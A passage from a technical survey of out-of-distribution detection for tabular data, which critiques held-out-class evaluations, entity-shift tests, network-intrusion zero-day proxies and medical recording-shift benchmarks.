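| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | about 500 | 2% |

When 1% of inputs are OOD, about six out of every seven alarms are false, even though the same detector looks excellent on a balanced test. To make half of the alarms correct, the operator would have to lower the false-alarm rate to about 0.8% without losing any detections. Confirming this rate takes a large ID test set, because 1,000 ID rows would produce only about eight false alarms.

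### What an average over classes hides

In 2020, Lee and colleagues tested Deep-MCDD, their method with one sphere per class, by holding out each class of four tables in turn. They compared it with the highest class probability and the Mahalanobis distance, both taken from an ordinary classifier with three hidden layers. Their first table, GasSensor, has 13,910 rows, 128 columns and six classes, one of which is ammonia. These are the AUROCs, each averaged over five-fold cross-validation:

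| Held-out class | Highest class probability | Mahalanobis distance | Deep-MCDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.575 | 0.959 | 0.961 |
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.949 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 0.970 |
| 3 | 0.959 | 0.759 | 0.997 |
| 4 | 0.787 | 0.967 | 0.992 |
| 5 | 0.787 | 0.699 | 0.970 |
| Mean | 0.743 | 0.877 | 0.980 |

The six results for the highest class probability have a standard deviation of 0.175 and a standard error of about 0.07 (0.175/√6), so the mean is roughly 0.74 ± 0.07. This spread does not show up in accuracy on the known classes, which was between 99.6% and 99.8% for all six classifiers.

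Even this standard error assumes that the six results are independent, and they aren't. Any two of the six classifiers share four of their five known classes, and the rows that count as OOD in one run help train the classifiers in the other five. Suppose classes 0 and 1 resemble each other. When either is held out, the classifier mistakes it for the other, so this one similarity lowers both results. The real uncertainty about a seventh class could then be larger than the formula gives. The five-fold cross-validation doesn't fix this, because it adds no classes.

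Comparing two detectors class by class is better than comparing their averages, because both are tested on the same held-out classes. The Mahalanobis distance beats the highest class probability by an average of 0.134, with a standard error of about 0.10, but the difference ranges from +0.45 to −0.20 across classes. This is weak evidence that it would do better on a new class. Deep-MCDD beats both on all six classes, which is much stronger evidence.

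The other three tables were Shuttle, DriveDiagnosis and MNIST, which is a set of handwritten digits treated as a table with one column per pixel. Averaging over the held-out classes gives:

| Table | Classes | Highest class probability, mean (range) | Mahalanobis distance, mean | Deep-MCDD, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GasSensor | 6 | 0.74 (0.50 to 0.96) | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Shuttle | 7 | 0.61 (0.00 to 0.98) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
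| DriveDiagnosis | 11 | 0.43 (0.04 to 0.82) | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.74 (0.49 to 0.90) | 0.73 | 0.89 |

On DriveDiagnosis, Deep-MCDD has the higher mean, but the Mahalanobis distance beats it on six of the 11 classes. On those six, the highest class probability has an AUROC below 0.35, so the classifier was usually more confident about the unknown class than about the known ones.

The most extreme result is an AUROC of 0.00, the worst possible, for one class of Shuttle. The classifier was more confident about practically every unknown row than about any known row. The AUPR for the same class is still 0.992, because Lee and colleagues count ID rows as positive and the class is tiny. About 13 OOD rows against 11,600 ID rows would give exactly these two values. Someone who read only the AUPR would conclude that the ranking was nearly perfect.

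### TabPFN v2 on four small tables

Leave-one-class-out gave much lower numbers when Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, applied it to TabPFN v2 and six other models. They used four tables: eye movements during reading, women's choice of contraceptive method, and the quality grades of red and white wines. For each held-out class, the test had equal numbers of novel and known rows. These are some of the average AUROCs:

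| Model | Eye movements | Contraceptive choice | Red wine | White wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2 | 0.511 | 0.522 | 0.533 | 0.667 |
| MLP, a plain neural network | 0.503 | 0.527 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| RealMLP, a tuned neural network | 0.510 | 0.514 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| XGBoost, a tree ensemble | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.567 | 0.533 |
| CatBoost, a tree ensemble | 0.507 | 0.512 | 0.467 | 0.367 |

Of the 28 results for the seven models, 19 are within 0.03 of chance. TabPFN v2 clearly wins only on white wine, although Cheng and colleagues write that it does consistently better than the other models on all four tables. On eye movements, it leads RealMLP by 0.001. The plain neural network beats it on contraceptive choice and red wine, and XGBoost also beats it on red wine.

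The way they computed the score may explain some of the poor results. According to their appendix, the confidence of a row is its highest predicted probability, and a row counts as novel if this confidence falls within a fixed low interval. The appendix doesn't make clear whether the AUROC uses the confidence itself or only the resulting yes-or-no decision. RealMLP's results on the wines suggest that it uses the decision. None of RealMLP's confidences on novel wines fell between 0.4 and 0.6, one of the intervals they tried, and both its AUROC and its AUPR are exactly 0.500 on both tables. A detector that never flags anything gets these values on a balanced test, while a continuous confidence would be unlikely to produce them on both tables.

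If that reading is correct, the AUROCs describe one particular cut-off and discard most of the ranking. The interval's lower end can also leave the most suspicious rows unflagged. With three known grades, a row's highest probability can be 0.35, close to the minimum of one third, and an interval from 0.4 to 0.6 would classify that row as known.

The tables are also a poor choice for this purpose. Wine grades are points on a scale, and the three classes in the eye-movement table mark a sentence as irrelevant, relevant or the correct answer to a question. A class held out from either table is hardly a new kind of thing, so the near-chance results are weak evidence about how well TabPFN v2 would detect a bicycle among shoes, lamps and books.

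### When every test row comes from a new entity

Less obviously, random splitting can make the ID side of the test easier. If a marketplace's table has many listings per seller, a random split puts some of each seller's listings in training and others in the test. The detector then has to accept new listings only from sellers in its training data, not from new sellers.

Wu and colleagues built NEO-Tab to measure detection on new entities, such as new sellers or later periods. They looked for tables with at least three classes and a column or official split that identifies the entities. The tables also had to be small enough for TabPFN v2, which handles at most 500 columns and ten classes, one of which has to be held out. Sixteen tables passed, and 14 of them had enough rows from new entities to test. In these 14, all the ID and OOD test rows come from entities absent from the context.

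They paired each trial with a random-split trial of the same size. The two trials used the same OOD rows and differed only in whether the ID rows came from new or familiar entities. On six tables from BeyondArena, familiar entities raised the AUROC of all eight detectors tested by between 5.2 and 15.8 points, where a point is 0.01. The isolation forest gained the least, and the Mahalanobis distance in TabPFN's embedding (its internal representation of a row) gained the most.

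The results for all 14 tables are more varied. The list below adds two detectors. A one-class SVM fits a boundary around the training rows, and ECOD measures how far each of a row's values lies in the tails of its column.

| Detector | AUROC, new entities | AUROC, random split |
|---|---|---|
| CCD | 0.818 | 0.865 |
| Nearest neighbours, tuned | 0.744 | 0.752 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.742 | 0.786 |
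| Mahalanobis distance in TabPFN's embedding | 0.736 | 0.856 |
| One-class SVM | 0.696 | 0.694 |
| OutFormer | 0.682 | 0.748 |
| ECOD | 0.631 | 0.625 |
| Highest class probability | 0.566 | 0.676 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that random splits overestimate the performance of every detector they tested, but the one-class SVM and ECOD did slightly worse with random splits than on new entities. The change in ranking is at least as important. With random splits, the Mahalanobis distance in the embedding is 0.9 points behind CCD, their own method, and far ahead of nearest neighbours. On new entities, it is slightly behind nearest neighbours and 8.2 points behind CCD.

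On the gesture phase table, TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 on rows of known classes from familiar entities, 0.76 on rows of the unknown class and 0.51 on rows of known classes from new entities. A detector that flags low confidence would therefore flag the new entities before the unknown class. Tabular foundation models seem especially sensitive to new entities. In a separate comparison, new entities lowered the AUROC of the highest class probability by 8.5 to 9.2 points for three such models, but by 5.1 for CatBoost and 2.1 for TabM, a neural network trained on each table.

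Two other practices can distort such tests. In the six BeyondArena tables, 62% to 92% of the OOD rows come from entities that also occur in the training data and the rest come from new entities, so an ordinary test mixes the change of class with a change of entity. Some researchers convert scores to ranks within the test batch. If every row in the batch comes from a new seller and all the scores rise together, the ranks stay the same, and the detector looks less affected by new sellers than it is.

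### Context-Calibrated Detection

Context-Calibrated Detection (CCD) holds out known entities to learn how a new entity's rows usually score. For example, a lamp from a new seller may be further from the context than 99% of the lamps from familiar sellers, but its distance is not suspicious if it exceeds that of only 60% of the listings from held-out sellers.

The method leaves the foundation model unchanged and uses no OOD rows:

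1. Divide the entities into at most five groups. Remove one group from the context, score its rows using the remaining context, and repeat for every group. Then do the same with random groups of rows, which leaves most entities partly in the context.
2. For each score, use the values from the removed entities as a reference distribution. Convert a new row's score to its position in that distribution, and then to a normal score. A row above 97.5% of the reference values gets 1.96.
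3. Compute three distances to the context: the average distance to the ten nearest rows, the same distance using only the directions that separate the known classes, and the Mahalanobis distance in the model's embedding.
4. Let S be the probability that a distance is larger for a row whose entity was removed than for a row from the random groups. Weight each distance in proportion to 1 − 2|S − ½|, and add the weighted normal scores. Rescale the sum so that it has a variance of one on the removed entities, and call the result v.
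5. Convert low confidence to a normal score u in the same way. Let a be the share of context rows on which the model's confidence stays above 0.9 after their own entities have been removed.
6. The final score is (v + au)/(1 + a).

In step 4, a distance with S = 0.5 does not distinguish new entities from familiar ones and gets full weight. It gets 60% of that weight at S = 0.7 and 20% at S = 0.9. In step 5, which handles confidence, a is close to one if the model stays confident about new entities, because low confidence is then informative. If the model becomes unsure about every new entity, a is close to zero, and the result depends almost entirely on the distances.

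The directions that separate known classes leave out columns irrelevant to the label, so a new seller's unusual values in those columns don't affect distances along those directions. CCD also uses a distance over all columns to catch unknown classes that differ only in the columns left out.

The method applies the exchangeability argument to entities instead of classes. If the removed entities and the future ones are exchangeable, the reference distribution shows how new entities score, apart from the effect of a slightly smaller context. Wu and colleagues state this as a proposition. They also state a theorem that limits how much adding the confidence can harm the distances, assuming both parts of the score follow normal distributions. Their November 2026 preprint omits the proofs. One prediction held in their development experiments, where the estimate of S from held-out entities had a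 rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.92 with its true value across tables.

### How strong the evidence for CCD is

CCD has an average AUROC of 0.818, against 0.744 for nearest neighbours tuned on ID data to be as insensitive as possible to new entities. CCD wins on 12 of the 14 tables, with p = 0.0012 in the comparison that Wu and colleagues treat as their primary test. After correction for multiple comparisons, its lead is significant against 14 of the 16 other detectors. The exceptions are TabPFN's own unsupervised mode, which gets 0.749 (corrected p = 0.173), and the Mahalanobis distance in the embedding (p = 0.059). On its worst table, CCD gets 0.488, slightly below chance.

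The ablation experiments only partly test the central idea, because none of them replaces the reference from held-out entities with one from familiar entities. Removing the confidence lowers the average AUROC by 3.3 points, removing the distance along class-separating directions lowers it by 2.4, and replacing the weights in step 4 with equal ones lowers it by only 0.7. Converting a single score to a position in a reference distribution doesn't change the order of the rows, so the reference can affect AUROC only through the way the scores combine. The reported results don't show how much of the 7.4-point lead comes from the held-out entities and how much from combining four scores.

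The choice of held-out class affects the score more than the choice between the two detectors. When Wu and colleagues held out the second-smallest class instead, CCD's average fell from 0.818 to 0.689 and tuned nearest neighbours fell from 0.744 to 0.641. Both drops are larger than the 0.074 gap between the detectors in the main test, so neither 0.818 nor 0.689 is a good estimate of CCD's average on the next unknown class.

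This second test is also a better check on overfitting. Wu and colleagues sensibly evaluated CCD on entities they had not used in development trials, but the tables and the rule for choosing the OOD class were the same. Although CCD never trains on OOD rows, its designers could measure how each version did against those same classes. On the second-smallest class, CCD's lead shrinks to 4.8 points. When they held out every class with at least 30 rows, for 69 combinations of table and class, the lead was 5.8 points, or 5.4 if each table counts once. The advantage seems real but somewhat smaller than the main result suggests.

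CCD is still not accurate enough to use unattended. Its average FPR95 is 50.3%. If OOD rows count as positive, a threshold that flags 95% of them also flags about half of the known rows. At that threshold, if 1% of rows were OOD, fewer than one alarm in 50 would be correct.

### Anomalies that matter to someone

The smallest class in a table may be of no special interest to the people who use it. Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026), in *MACRODATA*, separate tables with this kind of arbitrary outlier from tables whose outliers are abnormal in their own domain. Their suite has three parts:

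| Part | Tables | Source of the outliers |
|---|---|---|
| OddBench | 790 | Real abnormalities, such as fraud or faults |
| OvRBench | 856 | Classification tables, with one class set against the rest |
| SynBench | 800 | Synthetic data with known types of outlier |

Ding and colleagues built OddBench by searching Tablib, a collection of 627 million tables, for data that record some abnormality, and filtering the results. The abnormal rows become the outliers, and the training split contains only normal rows. They call these outliers semantic anomalies because the meaning of the label makes them abnormal. They call the outliers in OvRBench statistical anomalies because that benchmark takes ordinary classes and sets one against the others.

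OddBench thus holds out a class that somebody wants to catch. But a fraudulent payment can have ordinary values, especially if the fraudster wants to avoid attention, so a semantic anomaly need not be far from the normal rows. OddBench's tables also treat all normal rows as one class, which rules out confidence scores.

A larger and more varied suite guards against proxies that happen to match the test. Ding and colleagues argue that most outliers in the ADBench tables resemble Gaussian noise spread over all the columns. The neighbour distance suits such outliers, and FoMo-0D was trained on them directly, using clusters with inflated variance. DTE-NP ranks rows by their average squared distance to the nearest neighbours, so it is almost the same method as the neighbour distance. The success of all three on ADBench may therefore reflect the kind of outliers it contains more than how well they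 detect unknown classes in general. ADBench also includes near-duplicate tables, and one of its tables has only ten anomalies.

To discourage tuning on the test set, Ding and colleagues withhold the test labels of 100 tables from OddBench and 100 from OvRBench and score submissions themselves. In one set of AUROC rankings on MacrOData's online leaderboard, a detector called EGMM has the best average rank of 14 detectors, at 4.76. OutFormer averages 4.97, the neighbour distance 6.22, FoMo-0D 6.67 and the isolation forest 8.80. TabPFN's outlier detector leads by one point in Elo rating, which updates after each pairwise win or loss as in chess, and OutFormer drops to fourth.

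## Held-out attack types as proxies for new network attacks

The unknown class that matters most to a network operator is a new kind of attack. Researchers who build detectors for such attacks often hold out one type of known attack and call it a zero-day attack. In security, a zero-day attack exploits an undisclosed flaw, so defenders have had zero days to fix it. How well a held-out attack type serves as a proxy for a zero-day attack depends on what both look like in network traffic.

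### From packets to rows

Computers exchange data in packets, and a detector's table usually has one row per flow. A flow is a group of packets with the same protocol, the same two addresses and the same two ports (numbers that identify the programs at each end). *Network Intrusion Detection*, by Rosay, Cheval and colleagues, describes LycoSTand, a tool that turns recorded packets into flows with 82 columns. The columns include the flow's duration and summary statistics of the packet lengths and of the gaps between packets. They don't record what the packets contain, so two flows with different contents but the same sizes, timing and settings give the same row.

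Many of these columns, such as the number of bytes, have no upper limit. Bytes per second becomes infinite if a flow's recorded duration is zero. Duration has no natural maximum either, but an older tool, CICFlowMeter, closes any flow that lasts more than 120 seconds, and LycoSTand has a similar timeout. A long connection therefore becomes several rows.

Most of the results below come from CIC-IDS2017, a recording of five days of traffic in July 2017 in which four machines attacked ten others. Rosay and colleagues found mistakes in its original table, including in 23 columns that the current version of CICFlowMeter still miscalculates. They used LycoSTand to build a corrected table, Lycos2017.

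### Holding out an attack type

In *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection*, Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues (2021) leave one attack type out of training at a time and always keep benign traffic in. Their "zero-day detection rate" is the detection rate on the omitted type. Flagging a known attack is also correct, so only flagged benign flows count as false alarms.

Other papers use a fixed split. Manzoor, Khattar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Zero-Day Attacks in Digital Substations via In-Context Learning*, train on five of nine types of attack on electrical substations and report a detection accuracy above 85% on the other four, which they call zero-day attacks. *Jev-IDS* (2026) tests on 1,126 attack flows from an old benchmark. Of these, 300 belong to types absent from training, which it calls "novel", a more modest term than "zero-day".

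### Learning normal traffic or learning attacks

A detector can learn from benign traffic alone and flag everything that looks different. All attack types are then equally unknown to it, but it also flags unusual harmless traffic. Alternatively, it can learn to separate benign traffic from known attacks. This works very well on those attacks, but the detector may classify a new attack as benign.

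Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, compared both approaches on another corrected version of CIC-IDS2017. He grouped the attacks into six families, held out each in turn, and set every threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1%. The first three detectors below train on benign flows and the other five families, and the last two on benign flows alone. The FT-Transformer is a neural network for tables. These are the detection rates on the held-out family, averaged over five runs:

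| Held-out family | Random forest | XGBoost | FT-Transformer | Isolation forest | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (DoS) | 99% | 98% | 4% | 0% | 5% |
| Distributed DoS | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 1% |
| Port scan | 48% | 10% | 7% | 61% | 18% |
| Password guessing | 57% | 4% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Botnet | 94% | 21% | 18% | 2% | 5% |
| Web attack | 59% | 9% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 76% | 40% | 23% | 11% | 5% |

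The first three detectors catch at least 99.9% of attacks from families they trained on. Distributed denial of service is the only family that all three still detect when it is held out. Zaro suggests this is because it resembles ordinary denial of service, which remains in training. The detectors trained only on benign traffic miss it almost completely. The isolation forest, however, catches more port scans than any of the detectors trained on attacks.

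The benign-only detectors have low detection rates and a reputation for false alarms because benign traffic has a long tail of odd but harmless flows. A detector limited to 1% false alarms can flag only rows more unusual than almost all of that tail. AUROC can be high even when the detection rate at this limit is low. The isolation forest has an average AUROC of 0.88 on these families, and XGBoost gets 0.95 on port scans while detecting only 10% of them.

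Results also varied between runs that differed only in random choices, such as which flows went into training. The FT-Transformer detected 88% of the held-out botnet flows in one run and none in the other four. The botnet and web-attack tests had only 221 and 32 flows per run, so Zaro draws no conclusions about those families individually. But the random forest's detection rate on port scans also ranged from 23% to 85%, even with over 2,300 test flows.

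Zaro repeated the experiment on a second data set, where the random forest's average rose to 83% and XGBoost's to 71%. In *Are Existing Out-Of-Distribution Techniques Suitable for Network Intrusion Detection?*, Corsini and Yang (2023) tried six general OOD detectors on unknown malicious traffic and found that the detectors could identify a consistent portion of it, especially with better embeddings.

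### CLAD and CLOSR

Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, try to combine the two approaches. Their method, Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection (CLAD), trains on known attacks but uses them only as a contrast to benign traffic:

1. A neural network turns each flow into an embedding z of length one, which is a point on a sphere.
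2. The distance between two embeddings is d(z, z′) = (1 − z·z′)/2. It is 0 if they point the same way, 0.5 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are opposite.
3. For each benign flow in a training batch, the loss is the average of d² over the other benign flows plus the average of (1 − d)² over the attack flows. Training minimizes the average of this loss over the benign flows.
4. After training, the method averages the embeddings of all benign training flows and rescales the result to length one, giving a centre μ.
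5. The detection score of a new flow is −z·μ, which is higher the further its embedding points away from the centre.

For example, if a benign flow's embedding is 60° from another benign flow's and 90° from an attack's, the distances are 0.25 and 0.5, so the loss is 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.31. The loss is zero if the two benign embeddings coincide and the attack's embedding is directly opposite them.

The loss is based on a probability model in which benign embeddings follow a bell-shaped distribution on the sphere. Every comparison starts from a benign flow, so no term directly pulls different attacks together. Wilkie and colleagues argue that the model therefore learns the benign distribution without assuming that new attacks resemble known ones. However, the second part of the loss is zero only at the point opposite the benign flows, so known attacks still gather there.

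Held-out attacks can lie much closer to benign flows than to known attacks. In a validation experiment with two other attack types held out, Wilkie and colleagues measured the average cosine distance from the benign centre, on a scale from 0 to 2. The averages were 0.004 for benign flows, 1.92 for known attacks and 0.043 for held-out attacks, which correspond to angles of about 5°, 157° and 17°. The held-out attacks are therefore much closer to the benign flows than to a right angle, although Wilkie and colleagues describe them as lying in an intermediate region, consistent with being perpendicular to the centre. CLAD can still rank these attacks above most benign flows, but the threshold has to be close to the benign cluster, because one halfway to the known attacks would miss them.

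Contrastive Learning for Open-Set Recognition (CLOSR) extends the method to many classes, so that it can also name the type of a known attack. It gives each class c its own linear projection onto a separate sphere, applies the CLAD loss there with c in the role of benign traffic, and adds up the losses. Let s_c be the cosine between a new flow's embedding on sphere c and the centre of that class. A softmax over these cosines gives class probabilities p_c, and the detection score is

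−Σ p_c s_c².

With three classes, a perfectly placed known flow has cosines of 1, −1 and −1. All the squares are 1, so its score is −1, the lowest possible. An unknown flow with cosines of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1 scores −0.02. The method relies on unknown attacks being nearly perpendicular to the class centres, as random directions in many dimensions usually are. The 17° measured for CLAD suggests that this can't be assumed.

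### Results on the two held-out attacks

Wilkie and colleagues put half of each known class of Lycos2017 into training and half into the test. They kept two attack types out of training entirely. One exploits Heartbleed, a flaw in an encryption library, and the other is SQL injection, an attack on a website's database. They chose each model's settings by cross-validation on the training data, so the held-out attacks did not influence tuning. These are some of the AUROCs, averaged over 20 training runs:

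| Detector | Trains on attacks | Heartbleed | SQL injection | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAD | Yes | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| DUAD, an autoencoder with clustering | No | 0.987 | 0.884 | 0.936 |
| DAE-LR, an autoencoder with an added penalty | No | 1.000 | 0.778 | 0.889 |
| RENOIR, a pair of autoencoders | Yes | 0.781 | 0.992 | 0.886 |
| Siamese network | Yes | 0.692 | 0.997 | 0.845 |
| MLP, a plain neural network | Yes | 0.072 | 0.996 | 0.534 |

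CLAD's mean was 0.061 higher than that of DUAD, the best of the ten earlier models. On known attacks, its gain over the best earlier model was only 0.000065. CLOSR separated held-out attacks from all known classes with an AUROC of 0.974, compared with 0.801 for the best alternative. However, several alternatives were slightly more accurate on the known classes.

CLAD is the only one of the 11 models with an AUROC above 0.9 on both Heartbleed and SQL injection, which is valuable to an operator who doesn't know which kind of attack will come next. On each attack separately, an earlier model does about as well. DAE-LR beats CLAD on Heartbleed, and the Siamese network's AUROC is within 0.0003 of CLAD's on SQL injection.

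Different approaches work best on the two attacks. Every benign-only detector gets at least 0.955 on Heartbleed, while the plain neural network usually scores Heartbleed flows as more benign than benign ones. For SQL injection, the earlier models that train on attacks are far ahead, possibly because two other web attacks remain in the training data. The capture schedule in the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *IDS 2017* shows that those attacks targeted the same server on the same morning as the SQL injection, which lasted two minutes.

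The sample is also tiny. According to Rosay and colleagues, Lycos2017 contains 11 Heartbleed flows and 12 SQL injection flows. The Heartbleed attack lasted 20 minutes, and a single connection of that length would produce about ten flows if it were split every 120 seconds, so the 11 flows may all come from one connection. Zaro excluded Heartbleed from his experiments because it had too few flows.

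Wilkie and colleagues report that CLAD's lead is statistically significant, but their test compares repeated training runs, which add no new attacks or flows. Even if the next attack type is exchangeable with the two held-out classes, there is a one-in-three chance that it is harder to detect than both.

False alarms would still be a burden. At 95% detection of Heartbleed, which requires catching all 11 flows, CLAD's false-alarm rate is 0.73%. That is about 5,000 false alarms among the test set's nearly 700,000 benign flows.

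### What documented zero-day attacks look like

The institute recorded this traffic three years after Heartbleed became public, so it was no longer a zero-day attack. Calling it one assumes that what matters about a zero-day attack is that the detector has not trained on its traffic. In *Zero Day Attacks*, Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026) tested this assumption against records of real incidents.

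They first collected 42 incidents from vulnerability databases and security companies' reports. For each one, they extracted the root cause and the route of attack, then labelled whether the flaw or the attacker's behaviour was new. They also analysed 380 records from Google Project Zero and 892 from ZERO-DAY.cz. They classified these by type of flaw, using ChatGPT for a first pass and checking every label by hand. After removing overlaps, the three sources contain 937 distinct records.

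They conclude that documented zero-day attacks exploit undisclosed flaws but do not need new behaviour. Their main example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library that let attackers run their own code on a server. The flaw was new, but attackers had pursued that goal for years by other means. About 71% of the flaws across all the sources involve memory corruption, a long-known kind of programming error.

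Part of this finding is true by definition. Both repositories list only flaws that attackers exploited before disclosure, and Jibunoh and colleagues define a zero-day attack the same way, so every record had to involve an undisclosed flaw. The claim about behaviour is more informative, but it rests mainly on the 42 incidents and on written descriptions instead of network traffic. An attack with a familiar goal can still produce unfamiliar network flows, so we can't infer from the study how many of these attacks a flow-based detector would have caught.

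Jibunoh and colleagues include Heartbleed among zero-day attacks that often look statistically normal, yet the benign-only detectors in Wilkie and colleagues' test ranked the recorded Heartbleed flows as more anomalous than nearly all benign traffic. Both can be right, because Heartbleed is a software flaw and the recording captures only one 20-minute use of it. Another attack using the same flaw might produce quite different flows.

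### What a held-out attack can support

The inference from a held-out attack type to zero-day attacks has a gap that is easy to miss:

1. The detector never trained on the held-out type.
2. It flags most flows of that type at an acceptable false-alarm rate.
3. It can therefore detect at least one traffic pattern that was absent from training.
4. Future zero-day attacks will produce traffic that stands out in a similar way.
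5. The detector will therefore catch most of them.

The experiment supports the first three steps. Step 4 is a separate assumption about attacks, and the incident study is a good reason to doubt it. A new flaw doesn't necessarily produce a new traffic pattern, and if the traffic looks benign, neither a detector trained only on benign traffic nor one trained on attacks will flag it.

One reply is that new behaviour is worth detecting whether or not it counts as a zero-day attack. Jibunoh and colleagues agree, and object only to treating this as zero-day detection. An operator would want to know about a new kind of scan or flood even if it exploits no undisclosed flaw. Holding out an attack type is a sensible test of whether a detector can find such behaviour, although the small number of classes is still a problem.

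The incident study's finding also suggests that detectors trained on known attacks might catch some new ones. If attackers use new flaws to do familiar things, and those things are visible in the traffic, such a detector might recognize them. Holding out an entire attack type would then understate the detector's performance. Some evidence for this comes from Snort, a widely used detector based on fixed rules. Sarhan and colleagues describe an earlier test of Snort on 183 attacks that used flaws its rules did not cover, in which it still detected 17% of them. That test split the attacks by what defenders knew about the flaws, so it is closer to the meaning of zero-day than holding out a traffic class is.

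### When an opponent chooses the unknown

Unlike new product categories, network attacks may be deliberately designed to resemble normal traffic. *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (El-Yaniv and Nisenson, 2010) treats detection as a game. The defender chooses a probability of flagging each possible row, subject to a maximum false-alarm rate δ. The opponent, who may know both the benign distribution P and the detector, then chooses the distribution Q of the attack rows to minimize the detection rate.

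If the opponent can choose any Q, the defender can't guarantee a detection rate above δ, because the opponent can set Q equal to P. A fixed rule, which always makes the same decision about the same row, guarantees even less, because the opponent can restrict Q to rows the rule accepts. Flagging rows at random guarantees δ but is useless in practice.

A better guarantee requires a limit on what the opponent can do. Suppose benign traffic is 90% type X, 6% type Y and 4% type Z, no attack can succeed using type X, and the false-alarm rate can be at most 5%. A fixed rule can flag all of Z but not all of Y, so the opponent uses Y and is never detected. If the defender instead flags a random half of Y and Z flows, the false-alarm rate is exactly 5% and the detection rate is 50% whichever of the two types the opponent picks. El-Yaniv and Nisenson show more generally that randomizing can give the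 defender a significant advantage. The guarantee in this example depends on knowing that no attack can succeed using type X.

Held-out attacks don't show how well a detector will catch an attacker who adjusts traffic to avoid it. The attacks in CIC-IDS2017 came from standard penetration-testing tools, years before anyone trained the detectors discussed here, so they were not adapted to evade those detectors. Holding out more attack types would not make them exchangeable with attacks that target a particular detector.

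Wilkie and colleagues have not yet tested CLAD or CLOSR against such an opponent. Zaro tested his detectors on known attacks that he had modified to avoid detection, within limits meant to be realistic. The four detectors trained on attacks still caught between 91% and 99.7% of these, but their average rates on held-out families were only 23% to 76%. Resistance to disguised known attacks is therefore a poor proxy for detecting new ones. The two other detectors were trained only on benign traffic, so every attack is new to them. In a stress test with larger modifications, their detection rates fell to 0.5% for the isolation forest and 2.9% for the autoencoder.

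## Shifts that held-out classes do not represent

Held-out classes also fail to represent shifts that no attacker causes. A marketplace's rows can change because a seller starts reporting weights in grams, a sensor breaks, or a new warehouse cleans its data differently.

### New recording conditions

A held-out class shares its instruments and cleaning steps with the known classes, so holding it out changes only what the rows describe. It does not represent a change in how the data is recorded, such as a unit error, a sensor fault or a new site, which usually leaves the classes the same.

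A detector can therefore do very well on held-out classes and still miss a recording error. Suppose a software update swaps the two columns of the toy table. Rows of the second class, centred at (6,0), then appear near (0,6), where the classifier assigns them to the third class, and rows of the third class get the label of the second. Only the first class, a third of all rows, still gets correct labels. But the swap leaves the three clouds in the same places overall, so the distribution of the rows doesn't change. No detector that relies on the column values can detect the error, however many rows it receives.

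Most recording errors leave a trace in the data. *Unmasking the Chameleons*, a 2023 benchmark of medical tables, measures how well detectors identify crude errors. It uses intensive-care records from 54,826 patients in eICU and 18,180 in MIMIC-IV. Three types of neural network use a patient's first 48 hours of data to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. Seven detectors model the in-distribution rows directly, and another 17 are applied to one of these networks.

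The benchmark repeats the earlier scaling test by Ulmer and colleagues, multiplying one column by 10, 100 or 1,000 and averaging over 100 choices of column. These are some of the AUROCs on eICU:

| Detector | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 0.844 | 0.894 | 0.905 |
| Autoencoder | 0.805 | 0.884 | 0.900 |
| Mahalanobis distance in a ResNet's features | 0.744 | 0.889 | 0.913 |
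| Highest class probability, FT-Transformer | 0.509 | 0.558 | 0.713 |
| Highest class probability, plain network | 0.405 | 0.271 | 0.142 |

The plain network becomes more confident as the error grows, which the ReLU argument predicts. The FT-Transformer does not, although its confidence still rose in some directions in a two-column illustration.

No detector exceeded an AUROC of 0.92, even when the column's values were multiplied by 1,000. This may be partly because multiplication leaves zeros unchanged. If a fifth of the altered rows stay the same and a detector ranks all the others perfectly, its AUROC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

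Real unit errors can be smaller than any of these factors. Recording pounds as kilograms multiplies a weight by 2.2, so a patient who weighs 50 kg appears to weigh 110 kg, which is heavy but plausible. To detect the error, a detector would have to compare this weight with the patient's other measurements.

### A new hospital

For a larger change, the same benchmark trains models on one collection and treats the other as OOD, using only the columns they share. It also splits each collection by a patient property. Depending on the split, the ID patients are those over 70, those recorded as Caucasian, or those who first entered the cardiac and vascular unit, and all other patients are OOD.

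| OOD patients | ID data from | Autoencoder | Normalizing flow | Highest class probability, plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other collection | eICU | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.512 |
| The other collection | MIMIC-IV | 0.998 | 0.874 | 0.134 |
| Other ethnicities | eICU | 0.551 | 0.611 | 0.471 |
| Aged 70 or under | eICU | 0.500 | 0.497 | 0.463 |
| Other first care units | MIMIC-IV | 0.794 | 0.318 | 0.660 |
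| Aged 70 or under | MIMIC-IV | 0.568 | 0.516 | 0.524 |

According to the benchmark, detection is almost solved for far-OOD data but still an open problem for near-OOD data. However, different software pipelines prepared the two collections, so the autoencoder may be detecting differences between the pipelines as much as differences between the hospitals. Its AUROC of 0.998 doesn't show that it would detect a new hospital whose records go through the existing pipeline. Holding out one of the many hospitals in eICU would be a cleaner test. NEO-Tab has since made this kind of comparison for new entities.

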